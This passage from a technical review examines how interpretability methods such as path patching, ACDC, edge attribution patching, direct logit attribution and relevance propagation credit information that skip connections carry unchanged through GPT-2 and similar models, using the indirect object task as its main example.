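- For the next eight layers, the circuit has nothing happening at this position. The heads listed for those layers work elsewhere, on "John" and at the end of the sentence.
- In the tenth layer, two name movers at the last position read the stream at "Mary" and write the name into the stream there. The third does so one layer later.
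- The name stays in the stream at the last position until the unembedding matrix turns it into a logit.

The second step covers 16 blocks, and the explanation relies on "Mary" still being readable after all of them. Most of the circuit determines which position the name movers attend to. When Wang and colleagues made the S-inhibition heads' output point to the wrong position, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so "John" now had the higher logit. Switching the name in that output but leaving the position correct lowered the difference only to 1.77. The information the name movers read at "Mary" depends on the first layer, the skip connections, and whatever the blocks in between add.

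The published diagram draws the stream at "Mary" as a line leading to the name movers, but the line has no score. People tend to describe the circuit as a set of heads, and so do language models. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), researchers asked a language model about the circuit, and it recited heads by number and role.

### What the experiments left in place

Wang and colleagues counted a route as direct if it avoided other heads, even if it went through MLP blocks. In the strict sense, a direct path uses only skip connections. A name mover in the tenth layer has three MLP blocks after it, and its output can enter or skip each one. That makes eight routes to the model's output, and only one skips all three blocks. Wang and colleagues measured all eight together, so a large effect doesn't show that the name reached the end unchanged.

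"Interpretability in the Wild" has separate evidence for the strict direct path. It measures how far each name mover's output extends in the direction that raises a name's logit, leaving out the later MLP blocks. The more a name mover attended to a name, the further its output extended in that name's direction, with a correlation above 0.81. The name movers' output therefore raises the logit of the name they attend to even if no later block processes it.

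The main experiments also excluded the MLP blocks and embeddings. Wang and colleagues concentrated on the attention heads, reasoning that the task requires moving information between positions and that only heads do this. Replacing the output of any single MLP block after the first with an average from contrast prompts also did little harm. But replacing the outputs of all the MLP blocks after the first in this way lowered the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1, and replacing the first block's output alone had a similar effect.

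Eleven blocks are therefore essential as a group, though each seems dispensable on its own, and none is in the circuit. They might be adding to the stream at "Mary", supporting the heads that detect the second "John", or adjusting the final logits. The experiment disabled them at every position, so it can't distinguish these possibilities. Wang and colleagues left the question for future work.

This choice also affects pass-through. The experiments always took the embedding of "Mary" from the original prompt and left the skip connections from it to the name movers intact. Because they never interrupted this route, they couldn't score it, however much the model depends on it.

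The heads-only circuit becomes much larger when the parts it leaves implicit are written out. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced an automated search method called ACDC, drew the same circuit with MLP blocks as separate nodes. The circuit, with its 26 heads, then had 1,041 connections. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports a search in which a conventionally trained model of the same size needed about 4,000 of its 32,491 connections to reach 90% faithfulness on this task, measured on the output, and 16,000 to reach 95%.

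Some later work still counts only attention heads. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) tracks the same circuit through training and across model sizes. To judge how much the name movers and similar heads explain, it divides their direct effect by the direct effect of all heads. The ratio excludes MLP blocks and the skip connection, so it could be close to 100% even if they mattered a great deal.

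### The untested value

Wang and colleagues made the choice most relevant to pass-through at the next step back from the output, where they traced the name movers' queries but not their keys or values. Tracing the queries led them to the S-inhibition heads. They set the keys aside because "Mary" comes early in the sentence, before the model could know much about the task. They didn't trace the values because the name movers appeared simply to copy the token they attend to.

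Their evidence that name movers copy names came from a calculation on the weights. They took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP block, multiplied it by a name mover's weights as if the head attended only to that position, and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens in more than 95% of 1,000 samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

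This is good evidence about the head, but it doesn't show that the name reaches the head unchanged. The calculation uses the stream after the first layer, while the name movers read it eight or nine layers later. If the layers in between had replaced the name with something else, the copy score would be just as high. The first layer has also already changed the vector used in the calculation, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that the head copies the original embedding.

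The missing test would resemble the one for induction. A researcher would leave the direct path from the first layer to the name movers' values intact, and patch activations from contrast prompts into every route that passes through a head or MLP block in between. If the logit difference stayed about the same, pass-through would explain how "Mary" reaches the name movers.

Later work gives stronger evidence that the name movers copy names than that the names reach them unchanged. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) classifies all three name movers as name copiers from their weights alone. It then compares the weight-based scores with what the heads write when the model processes "This is a document about" followed by a name. With attention restricted to the name, the correlation was 0.94. The name is evidently still available when these heads read it,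 but the correlation can't show whether it stayed unchanged in the residual stream or some block rewrote it first.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found similar mover heads in GPT-2 medium, which has twice as many layers as GPT-2 small, and concluded that they belong to a general procedure for copying one item from a list of options. The value route is therefore relevant to more than names. But the names in the original experiments were all single tokens, the easiest case for pass-through. A name that GPT-2 splits into two tokens, such as "Nathan", would need at least one head to combine them.

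Variengien, who co-authored the circuit paper, reported the closest test to the missing one in a comment on *Some lessons learned from studying indirect object*, the team's companion post. He used causal scrubbing, which is related to path patching but more general, on 100 prompts. In his first experiment, he let the circuit's paths pass through any MLP block and took everything outside them from a sentence with different names. The model kept 50% of its logit difference on average. In the second, he let the name movers' keys and values come only from the first MLP block, and let the circuit's heads affect each other only directly. The model then kept 22%.

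The second experiment restricted the keys and several other connections as well as the value route, so any of these changes could have caused the drop from 50% to 22%. If only the value route had changed, the drop would be the best available evidence against pass-through. The results also varied greatly between prompts, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 percentage points. Variengien concluded that the circuit was still among the best small sets of routes to look at, but that many more routes matter, and he knew of no concise way to describe them.

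Variengien's 50% is well below the 87% that Wang and colleagues had reported for the same circuit, partly because of the skip connection. To get the 87%, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average and left the circuit's own heads intact. What the circuit's heads write stays in the stream, so later heads can use it even if the circuit doesn't link them. The name movers, for example, could still read what the induction heads had written at the second "John". Variengien's test cut the routes that weren't part of the circuit. It also used values from individual sentences instead of averages, which he thought did more damage.

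Even so, restricting the routes doesn't always lower the score. Miller and colleagues replaced individual connections instead of whole heads, at the positions that the circuit specifies, and the median score was well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured "Mary" more strongly than the full model did. Both 50% and more than 100% are scores for the circuit's listed routes, under different rules for what to replace and with what, and neither measures the direct path from "Mary".

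*IPE* (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer method that can, in principle, score one route at a time. It removes a source's contribution from the input of the next component on the route, recomputes that component, and passes only the resulting change to the component after it. Every other component keeps its original input. The method treats MLP blocks as separate components, so each step between components is a direct path in the strict sense. The shortest route goes straight from the embedding to the output, so information that passes through the model unchanged gets its own score.

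To keep the search manageable, Brunello and colleagues start at the output and extend a route backwards only if the part found so far has enough effect. On GPT-2 small, the method recovered 97.5% of the nodes in the indirect object circuit but only 47.6% of its connections. It worked less well on a Qwen 2.5 model, which has many more layers, scoring 0.35 on a benchmark version of the task, against 0.28 for a random choice of connections. Brunello and colleagues suspect that it found too few connections for a model of that size.

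## Automated circuit discovery and the choice of contrast prompt

With path patching, a researcher must choose which routes to test, and Wang and colleagues never tested the one that brings "Mary" to the name movers. Automated circuit discovery removes most of that choice by scoring every connection in the model. But the researcher still chooses the contrast prompt, and these methods score anything that is the same on both prompts as zero, no matter how much it contributes to the answer.

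### A graph made of direct paths

The standard graph has a node for each attention head and MLP block, one for the embeddings and one for the output logits. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, derive its edges from how components add to the residual stream. If a component computes f(a + b), where a and b are the outputs of two earlier components, both of those components have an edge to f. Each node therefore has an edge to every later node.

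The skip connection isn't a node in this graph, because it computes nothing, but it is what makes edges between distant layers possible.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. The number is so high because each head has separate inputs for its query, key and value. Only 577 edges connect a component's output to whatever comes immediately after it. The other 98% skip at least one block, so nearly the whole graph consists of direct paths. Only one edge, from the embeddings to the logits, carries information past every block.

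The graph therefore includes pass-through, and a method can score it. But the graph doesn't show how many blocks an edge skips. Chen and colleagues found a circuit for the indirect object task with only three edges: from the embeddings to the first MLP block, from there to the value input of a head in the eleventh layer, and from that head to the output. The middle edge skips 18 blocks, but in a diagram it looks the same as an edge between neighbours.

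An edge also represents a vector as the component that wrote it produced it. If a later component writes the negative of that vector, the two cancel in the residual stream, but the original edge stays in the graph because the component that reads the stream receives each vector by a separate edge.

### Pruning edges and estimating their effects

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced ACDC, which removes edges one at a time. ACDC compares outputs by their KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when the two are identical.

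1. Start with the full graph and choose a threshold.
2. Take the output node first, then work back through the earlier nodes towards the input.
3. For each edge into the current node, replace what it carries with its value from the contrast prompt, and measure how much further the output moves from the full model's output.
4. If the increase is below the threshold, leave the edge replaced for good. Otherwise, restore it.

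The edges that ACDC keeps form the circuit. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small has to continue sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges for this task, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

Testing each edge takes another run of the model, which becomes expensive in large models. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, run the model once on each prompt and then make one backward pass, which computes gradients. The score of an edge from writer u to reader v is

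score = (z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v L

Here z_u is the output of writer u on the original prompt, and z′_u is its output on the contrast prompt. The gradient ∇_v L measures how sensitive the loss L is to small changes in the input of reader v. The score is the change in u's output multiplied by this sensitivity. The edges with the largest absolute scores form the circuit.

The estimates are rough. On a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates only weakly matched the true patching effects (R² = 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect linear fit). The method still recovered circuits found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks.

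One weakness is that a gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of a point. If the loss happens to be flat at the original prompt, every score is zero, even if moving all the way to the contrast prompt would change the loss a great deal. Hanna and colleagues therefore average the gradient over several blends of the two prompts' embeddings:

score = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ ∇_v L, with the sum over m blended inputs

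This method is called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). Five blends are enough in practice. It corrects only the second factor in the score, so when a writer's output is the same for both prompts, its edges still score exactly zero.

### A zero for most of the logit

Suppose the logit of the right answer is the sum of two parts. A vector that the skip connection carries to the output adds 5 on both the original prompt and the contrast prompt. A head adds 1 on the original prompt and −1 on the contrast prompt. So the logit is 6 on the original prompt and 4 on the contrast prompt.

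Because the logit is a sum, its gradient with respect to each part is 1, so an edge's score equals the change in its value. In absolute value, the head's edge scores 2 and the carried part scores 0, even though the carried part makes up five-sixths of the logit.

The zero means that the carried part has the same value on both prompts, so replacing it with its contrast value has no effect. The model still uses the carried part, since removing it would lower the logit from 6 to 1.

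A different contrast prompt gives different scores for the same computation:

| What the contrast prompt changes | Carried part adds | Head adds | Score of carried part | Score of head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the head's output | 5 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Only the carried part | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | −1 | 5 | 2 |

The usual test of a finished circuit doesn't reveal the problem. Hanna and colleagues measure faithfulness, here of the output, as

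(m − b′) / (b − b′)

where b is the full model's performance on the original prompts, b′ its performance on the contrast prompts, and m the performance when only the circuit's edges carry original values. With the first contrast prompt in the table, b is 6 and b′ is 4. A circuit that contains only the head's edge takes the carried part from the contrast run, where it is still 5. So m is 6, and the circuit scores 100%. The test "corrupts" every edge outside the circuit, but swapping a vector for an identical one corrupts nothing.

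### Tokens that both prompts share

Real tasks produce exact zeros of this kind. Only the last token's embedding can reach the output unchanged, and contrast prompts usually end in the same token as the originals. This is true of the example prompts for all six tasks that Hanna and colleagues test. For instance, "The nurse said that" becomes "The man said that", and "Tirana, the capital of" becomes "Brasilia, the capital of". For such a pair, the edge from the embeddings to the logits necessarily scores zero, however much the last token contributes.

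The choice of contrast prompt also determines whether the path that carries "Mary" can add to an edge's score. For the indirect object task, Hanna and colleagues change only the second "John" to a third name, such as "Sally". "Mary" comes earlier in the sentence, and GPT-2's heads cannot attend to later tokens, so every vector at its position is identical on the two prompts. What the name movers read there therefore adds nothing to any edge's score. If a circuit leaves out the edges that deliver "Mary" from that position, the contrast run still supplies the name. Wang and colleagues replace all the names in their contrast prompts, so with those prompts the same path could add to the scores.

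*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* includes tests of ACDC on two tiny transformers whose correct circuits were known, because a compiler, tracr, had built them from short programs, one of which reverses a list. Parts of these programs use only the position of a token, which the model receives as a vector added to the embedding. Ordinary contrast inputs change the tokens but not the positions, and with them ACDC recovered none of these parts. It found them only after the researchers also randomised the position vectors in the contrast inputs.

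ACDC recovered both compiled circuits perfectly when it replaced edges with zeros instead of contrast values. With contrast values, it scored 0.68 and 0.20 at picking out the right edges, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5. But zeros aren't a general remedy, since on the indirect object task, using KL divergence, they lowered the score from 0.87 to 0.54.

The problem also occurs with images. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) apply ACDC to image classifiers, using a graph that includes an edge straight from the input to the logits. They make each contrast image by cutting out the object and filling the hole with plausible background. A model may recognise a zebra partly by the grassland around it, but the grassland's embeddings are the same in both images, so ACDC can't detect what they contribute through edges that carry them directly to later components.

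Even when a contrast prompt changes a carried vector, adding up scores can hide the effect. Automated methods usually sum an edge's scores over all token positions, so the edge that brings "Mary" to a name mover shares one score with the same edge at every other word. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, found that positive and negative scores at different positions often cancel. They ranked GPT-2 small's edges on the indirect object task with and without this cancellation, and 17.1% of the top 1% of edges differed, compared with only 3.9% when they used the same ranking method on different samples of prompts. Their version scores each position separately and, on the greater-than task, reaches similar faithfulness with far fewer edges.

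### What subtraction is for

Ferrando and Voita show how much a contrast prompt can remove from a circuit. Their method, Information Flow Routes, works without a contrast prompt but can also compare two runs. On the indirect object task, the routes in GPT-2 small contained most of the heads Wang and colleagues had found, and several others active on nearly every prompt. These generic heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted how often each head was active on the contrast prompts. Previous-token heads mattered for both kinds of prompt, so they too looked unimportant in the comparison.

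Changing the contrast prompt's start year by one changed the results on the greater-than task. The study that first mapped the task's circuit used contrast prompts with start years ending in 01. Ferrando and Voita found that the heads important for the original prompts were just as important for these contrast prompts, which makes sense because a model still has to compare numbers to avoid answering "00". When they used years ending in 00 instead, the heads thought to do the comparison were less important than they were for the original prompts.

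They conclude that patching is fragile, but this experiment supports this only indirectly. They counted how often heads were active, and a head can be equally active on two prompts while writing different vectors. Patching would detect such a difference, and the original study did find these heads with the 01 prompts. Their results show more clearly that the heads that are important for the task are not all the same as the heads that are more important for it than on the contrast prompt.

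Researchers subtract the shared part on purpose. To continue the sentence about Mary and John, a model has to process English, work out that a name is likely to come next, and choose between two names. A circuit for all of this would be very hard to read. As *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* explains, most studies focus on a narrow behaviour to isolate the algorithm for one task. A good contrast prompt keeps the grammar and setting and changes only what the task depends on. If researchers want to know why the logit in the toy case is 6 on one prompt and 4 on the other, the head fully explains the difference, and a high score for the carried part would be a distraction.

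This is a good defence of claims about differences between prompts, but it doesn't justify calling the resulting circuit everything the model needs to produce the answer, or treating an absent edge as unused. A second contrast prompt would often resolve this with little extra work. In the indirect object task, changing only the repeated name tests how the model chooses between the names, and changing "Mary" as well tests how her name reaches the output. The ACDC paper suggests automating such variations to learn what different parts of a circuit do.

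### Many circuits for one task

An absent edge is also weak evidence because the same method can find quite different circuits for the same task. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied this with literal copying in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again, and the model has to produce the target. They drew the words from four bands, grouped by how common the words are in the training data, plus a mixed control. They ran ACDC on three samples for each of these five conditions in five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

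In the largest model, only 21–27% of a circuit's edges appeared in all three circuits from the same band. Yet across the five models, a circuit was 99–102% as accurate on another sample from its band as on its own sample. Edges that seemed specific to one band helped 81–97% as much on the other bands as on their own. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the strictly shared core and the full circuits.

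Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers either to copy a word from the prompt or to answer from a memorised table, depending on the first token. In the six models where separate tests confirmed that these two rules used different components, the circuits for the two rules shared 21% of their edges, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. Circuits with different edges worked almost equally well across bands on subject–verb agreement, as they had on copying.

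The likely reason is redundancy. When several edges can deliver the same information, ACDC can remove one without much effect, and small differences between samples determine which one it keeps. The residual stream makes this redundancy easy to produce, as with the induction heads that received a token both by the direct path and through first-layer duplicates.

ACDC may make pass-through along the direct path look more essential than it is when either of two inputs is enough. It removes whichever input it tests first and keeps the other, as a toy example in the ACDC paper confirms. By default, it tests edges from later components before those from earlier ones. If an original embedding and a later copy were each sufficient, ACDC would therefore tend to drop the copy and keep the original.

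Chen and colleagues deliberately looked for different circuits by training a search to find small circuits for the indirect object task in GPT-2 and penalising it for reusing edges from earlier results. Two of the circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, always gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one but shared only 96 edges. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46, so the overlap is about twice what chance would produce, though Chen and colleagues call it close to chance. After 20 searches, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit. Existing methods were also unstable. ACDC's circuits changed when the researchers changed the order in which it visited heads within a layer, and edge attribution patching chose different edges when only the names in the prompts changed.

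These searches replaced omitted edges with zeros, so no contrast run could supply a missing name. Even so, a circuit can give the right answer without working as the full model does. The three-edge circuit gave the right name 86.7% of the time, but its only attention head is a negative name mover, which lowers the scores of names. With its query and key inputs set to zero, the head probably attends about equally to every word. It would then lower the score of "John" twice and that of "Mary" once, so "Mary" would score higher even though no component had computed who received the drink.

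In the copying study, by contrast, the original and contrast prompts differed only in the five repeated words. The target word was in one of the 16 positions that stayed the same, so none of the 75 circuits can show whether it reached the copying heads unaltered. When Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced omitted edges with zeros instead of values from the contrast runs, accuracy in the larger models fell to near chance. This is consistent with the contrast runs having supplied essential information, but zeros can also disrupt a model by putting it in a state that never normally occurs.

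The way researchers count edges can hide a similar dependence. Many studies, including Wang and colleagues' 87% test, keep a selected component's entire output, which then also reaches components that the circuit does not connect it to. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the effect on the core of edges shared by all five conditions. Keeping entire outputs raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest, compared with keeping only the selected edges. Most of the core's apparent success in the largest model therefore came from direct paths outside it.

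## Splitting the final output among components

Direct logit attribution needs only one run of the model and no contrast prompt. It takes the final vector in the residual stream and divides its effect on a token's logit among the vectors that add up to it. Because it doesn't subtract one run from another, it still counts information that a contrast prompt would have shared, including information that passes through the model unchanged.

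### A logit as a sum

After the last layer, the stream at the last position is

x_final = e + c₁ + c₂ + ... + c_n

Here e is the embedding of the last token, and each c is what one head or MLP block wrote. The logit of a token t is a weighted sum of this vector's entries after normalisation, so every term has its own share:

share of c = (c · u_t) / s

The vector u_t is the column of the unembedding matrix for t, with the fixed parts of normalisation folded in, and s is the divisor of the final normalisation. The shares add up to the logit, apart from constants such as biases.

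With invented numbers and s = 10, the logit of "Mary" in the sentence about Mary and John might divide like this:

| Term in the final stream | c · u_t | Share of the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "to", the last word | −1 | −0.1 |
| A name mover head | 25 | 2.5 |
| All other components | 6 | 0.6 |
| Total | 30 | 3.0 |

The division is exact only while s stays at 10, but removing the head also shortens the final vector, which lowers s. If s fell to 8, the logit would be 5/8, or about 0.6, instead of the 0.5 the table predicts. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, found that this rescaling can make a removal's effect on GPT-2's raw logits appear to have the wrong sign. Comparing the predicted token's logit with its closest competitor's is safer, because much of the rescaling affects both.

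The first row of the table, the embedding, passes through the model unchanged. Its contribution takes one multiplication to compute but is easy to leave out. Oskin's sum covers neurons and attention outputs and treats the embedding separately. To test the embedding alone, Oskin set every neuron and attention output at the last position to zero in a 12-layer model with GPT-2 small's design. The model still produced the same token in 12% of 150 confident predictions.

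Oskin set those predictions aside before looking for the smallest set of components that could reproduce each of the others. The median of eight components out of 46,080 therefore describes only predictions that pass-through can't reproduce by itself. Excluding the rest is reasonable, since no component deserves credit for a token that appears without any of them. The 12% doesn't measure how much the embedding matters in the intact model, because zeroing everything else also removes support for competing tokens.

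### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the same projection to the whole stream at a middle layer. It shows what the model would predict if the remaining blocks added nothing and the skip connections carried the current vector straight to the output. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020, and Curth and colleagues used it to find correct answers that later layers overturned.

The lens fully counts information that passes through a layer unchanged, but mixes it with everything else in the stream, so it can't show whether a layer left a name alone or erased and rewrote it.

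A low score doesn't show that information is missing either, because the information may lie in directions that the unembedding matrix barely reads. In Oskin's model, the first two layers move the current token out of the directions that the unembedding matrix reads, and the predicted token appears in those directions only about two-thirds of the way through the model. Oskin also scored connections between components in the middle of the model. When Oskin used the unembedding matrix to score them, the writing and reading components seemed unrelated, with a correlation of −0.02. The correlation rose to 0.28 when Oskin instead used the average vector that the reading layer receives for each token.

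Part of the reason is that layers repeatedly rotate the residual stream. In this model, a fixed linear function of the incoming vector, mostly a rotation, accounts for 74% of a typical layer's update. Information can survive such a rotation, but it no longer has the direction a component first gave it, so it hasn't strictly passed through unchanged.

### The credit for "Mary"

In the table above, the name mover head gets 2.5 of the 3.0. The embedding of "Mary" gets nothing because it is at a different position in the stream and so isn't part of the sum. The attribution correctly identifies what wrote the name at the last position, but a reader could easily conclude that the head was the source of the name, when it only copied it from an earlier position.

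Direct attribution generally favours late components. Oskin found that it gave the later half of the model about twice as much credit as the earlier half. Yet removing the 16 highest-scoring components from the later half changed 32% of predictions, only slightly more than the 29% changed by removing the top 16 from the earlier half.

Tracing the credit back through the head's value input corrects the omission. If the attention weights and divisors stay fixed, every vector c in the stream at "Mary" has its own share of the logit through that head:

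share of c through the head = a · (cW · u_t) / (s · s′)

Here a is the attention weight from the last position to "Mary", W is the product of the head's value and output matrices, and s′ is the divisor applied to the stream at "Mary" before the head reads it. The head's 2.5 might then split into 0.6 for the embedding of "Mary", 1.4 for the first MLP block's output at that position, 0.3 for later blocks at that position, and 0.2 for other positions.

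The embedding's 0.6 and the first MLP block's 1.4 both reach the head by a direct path. The MLP block produced its vector partly from the embedding, so some of the 1.4 also comes from the original word, but working out how much requires a rule for splitting a nonlinear block's output among its inputs. Because this calculation holds attention fixed, it can't explain why the head attended to "Mary" rather than "John".

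### Terms that cancel

Direct logit attribution also treats every vector as if it stayed in the stream until the end. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a head whose output does not. They studied GELU-4L, a four-layer language model, and measured how much of a vector b remains in the stream a with

projection ratio = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

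A ratio of 1 means b is fully present, and 0 means it is gone. For one first-layer head, the ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer and fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention block. Six of the eight heads in that block wrote in the opposite direction and together removed a median of 90.7% of the vector.

The six erasing heads were responding to the first head's output itself. When Janiak and colleagues subtracted that output from the six heads' value inputs but left it in the residual stream, the ratio stayed at 0.91. So the direct path had carried the output unchanged to the heads that erased it.

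The erased vector and its negatives remain as terms in the final sum. The total is still right, but the first head gets credit for an effect that mostly never reaches the output. Over 30 text samples, its credit and the erasing heads' credit had a correlation of −0.70, and the erasing heads took away about 0.61 for every 1 that the first head appeared to add. The method overestimates pass-through here rather than overlooking it, because it credits the first head as if its vector had continued past the third layer.

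Janiak and colleagues then wrote four prompts to exploit the error. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and attribution credits the first-layer head with favouring "bottom" over "top". When they replaced the head's input with 300 unrelated texts, its credit hardly changed, while that of other high-scoring heads changed a lot.

Janiak and colleagues concluded that the head does not directly contribute to these predictions. The replacement test alone can't establish this, since a head that always favoured "bottom" by the same amount would also pass it. The erasure is better evidence, but going by the average slope, about 39% of the head's credit remains. The head may also matter indirectly, because other components can read its output before the third layer removes it. They recommend checking attribution with activation patching and with prompts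 that have different answers. They found this pattern in one head of one small model.

Opposing terms are common in larger models, but they don't necessarily involve erasure, since two components can push a logit in opposite directions for unrelated reasons. In Oskin's main model, the terms that lowered the predicted token's logit added up to 20 times the net total; the median across 18 models was 7 times. Oskin needed 53 neurons and attention outputs to reach 90% of the net total, but 23,971 to reach 90% of the total when signs were ignored. A claim that pass-through supplies some percentage of a logit is therefore meaningless unless it states which total it is a percentage of.

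### Gradients and relevance at a skip connection

Gradients offer one way to trace credit through nonlinear blocks. For a layer that computes y = x + F(x), *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives the derivative as

I + ∂F/∂x

The I comes from the skip connection, so an ordinary gradient always includes pass-through, but it combines this with the block's effect. In the earlier two-layer example, the second layer received 3, squared it to get 9, and returned their sum, 12. Its gradient is 1 + 6 = 7. Multiplying by the input gives 21, of which 3 comes from the skip connection and 18 from the block, twice the 9 that the block added.

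*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks a model's weights into small subcomponents. It separates the two effects by stopping the gradient at every subcomponent except the source. In the toy example, this would remove the 18 and leave the 3. The method needs this step because a subcomponent's direct effects can skip many layers.

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output and passes a fixed total back through the network. At the addition, it has to divide 12 between the skip connection and the block, and researchers have used several rules:

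| Method | Skip connection | Block | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3 | 18 | 21 |
| Relevance, in proportion to size | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Relevance, in equal halves | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Relevance, everything to the block | 0 | 12 | 12 |

In this example, all the credit returns to the same x, whichever rule applies. In a transformer, an attention block also reads other positions, so credit that the skip connection doesn't receive can end up on other words. Convolutions in image networks similarly spread that credit to neighbouring pixels.

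Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024) compared the rules on an image classifier in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*. They added pixels to a picture in order of credit to see how quickly the classifier recognised the object, removed them in the same order to see how quickly it failed, and subtracted the second score from the first. The result was 0.510 when the unmodified skip connections received no credit, 0.517 when credit was split equally, and 0.545 when it was split in proportion to size. Measuring the carried signal therefore helped, while assuming an equal split made almost no difference. But rounding the finished credit map to eight levels raised the score by 0.134, far more than any choice of split.

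The equal split remains in use. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applies it to residual connections, and *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* (2026) applies it to a weather model. The equal split has the same weakness as the assumed half in attention rollout.

Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, try to measure the split for each image. They multiply each layer's output and input by the same gradient, add up the absolute values, and divide the credit in proportion:

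block's share = (output total) / (output total + input total)

Taken literally, this formula doesn't do what they intend, because the layer's output already contains the carried input. If a layer changes nothing, the two totals are equal and the block still gets half. Their method outperformed ten others on most tests of image explanations, but they didn't test the skip rule separately from their new weighting of attention heads.

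A proportional split that keeps signs can produce credits much larger than the amount being split when the two branches nearly cancel. If the skip connection carries 10 and the block adds −9, the output is 1. A credit of 1 is then split into 10 for the skip connection and −9 for the block, and further cancellations can multiply these numbers again. *REACH* (2026), which analyses a network for vehicle radio signals, uses gradient times input to avoid dividing by such a small sum. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) found visible artefacts in image explanations when the two branches' contributions differed greatly in size, and normalises the contributions before adding them.

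Relevance rules can greatly improve estimates of patching effects in language models. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaced the gradient in attribution patching with relevance coefficients. On 100 indirect object prompts, the correlation between the estimated and true patching effects for GPT-2 Large's MLP outputs was 0.006 with gradients and 0.956 with relevance coefficients.

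RelP's special rules cover normalisation, attention and activation functions but not the addition at the skip connection, which is already linear. The improvement therefore comes from how RelP handles the blocks, not from a new treatment of information that passes through unchanged. RelP also still assigns zero to anything the two prompts share.

Relevance scores also depend on how a programmer arranges a calculation. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. Splitting credit equally at each multiplication gives 2, 3 and 4 scores of 6, 6 and 12 if the computer multiplies 2 by 3 first, but 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies 3 by 4 first. In BERT, relevance scores agreed better with the effect of removing words when credit passed only through attention's values than when it also passed through the attention weights.

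### Tracing credit back to the words

Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, combine these ideas in a method called UNPACK. It starts with each component's direct share of the logit. It divides a head's share among the positions the head attended to, then among the vectors in the stream at those positions, and treats MLP blocks similarly. It repeats this until it has traced every share back to the input embeddings. The method needs only a single run of the model.

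On 100 indirect object prompts in GPT-2 small, the best of six versions gave the most credit to the right name 97% of the time. It traces queries, keys and values, and gives each a third of the credit, which is another assumed split. A version that traced only keys succeeded 21% of the time. Chen, van Stein and Plaat didn't test tracing only values, which would carry the name itself.

When the positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, their method divides by 0.8 times the sum of the absolute values instead of by the small net sum. In the example of 10 and −9, it divides by 15.2, which gives shares of 0.66 and −0.59. This keeps the shares small, but they no longer add up to 1, so most of the credit is lost. Without this adjustment, the right name got more credit than the second mention of the other name on only five of ten test prompts.

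"Mary" would also get the most credit in a model that simply copied the name, so the 97% doesn't show that the method has found the circuit. Chen, van Stein and Plaat therefore looked at "John", which occurs twice. If the model is using the circuit, the second "John" should give the name less support than plain copying would. For comparison, they used sentences with three different names.

| Credit in GPT-2 small, as a percentage of all positive credit | |
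|---|---|
| First "John", towards predicting "John" | 22.2 |
| Second "John", towards predicting "John" | 7.3 |
| Unrepeated name in the same place, towards predicting itself | 23.9 |
| Unrepeated name in the same place, towards predicting a different name | 8.7 |

The first "John" keeps about as much support for its own name as copying predicts, while the second gives that name no more support than an unrelated name would, so the same word gets different credit depending on how the model uses it. The first mention also got more credit than the second in all five Pythia models tested, which ranged from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The gap was between 25 and 81 percentage points and didn't grow steadily with model size. The right name ranked first on 76% of prompts in the smallest Pythia model and on every prompt in the other four. All of these results come from one task.

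UNPACK sends all credit to embeddings by design, so credit reaching an embedding doesn't show that information passed through the model unchanged. The individual routes are more informative. In one prompt, the largest route into the value input of an S-inhibition head carried 14.5% of the credit. It ran from the embedding of the second "John" through the first MLP block, then skipped 14 blocks to reach the head in the ninth layer.

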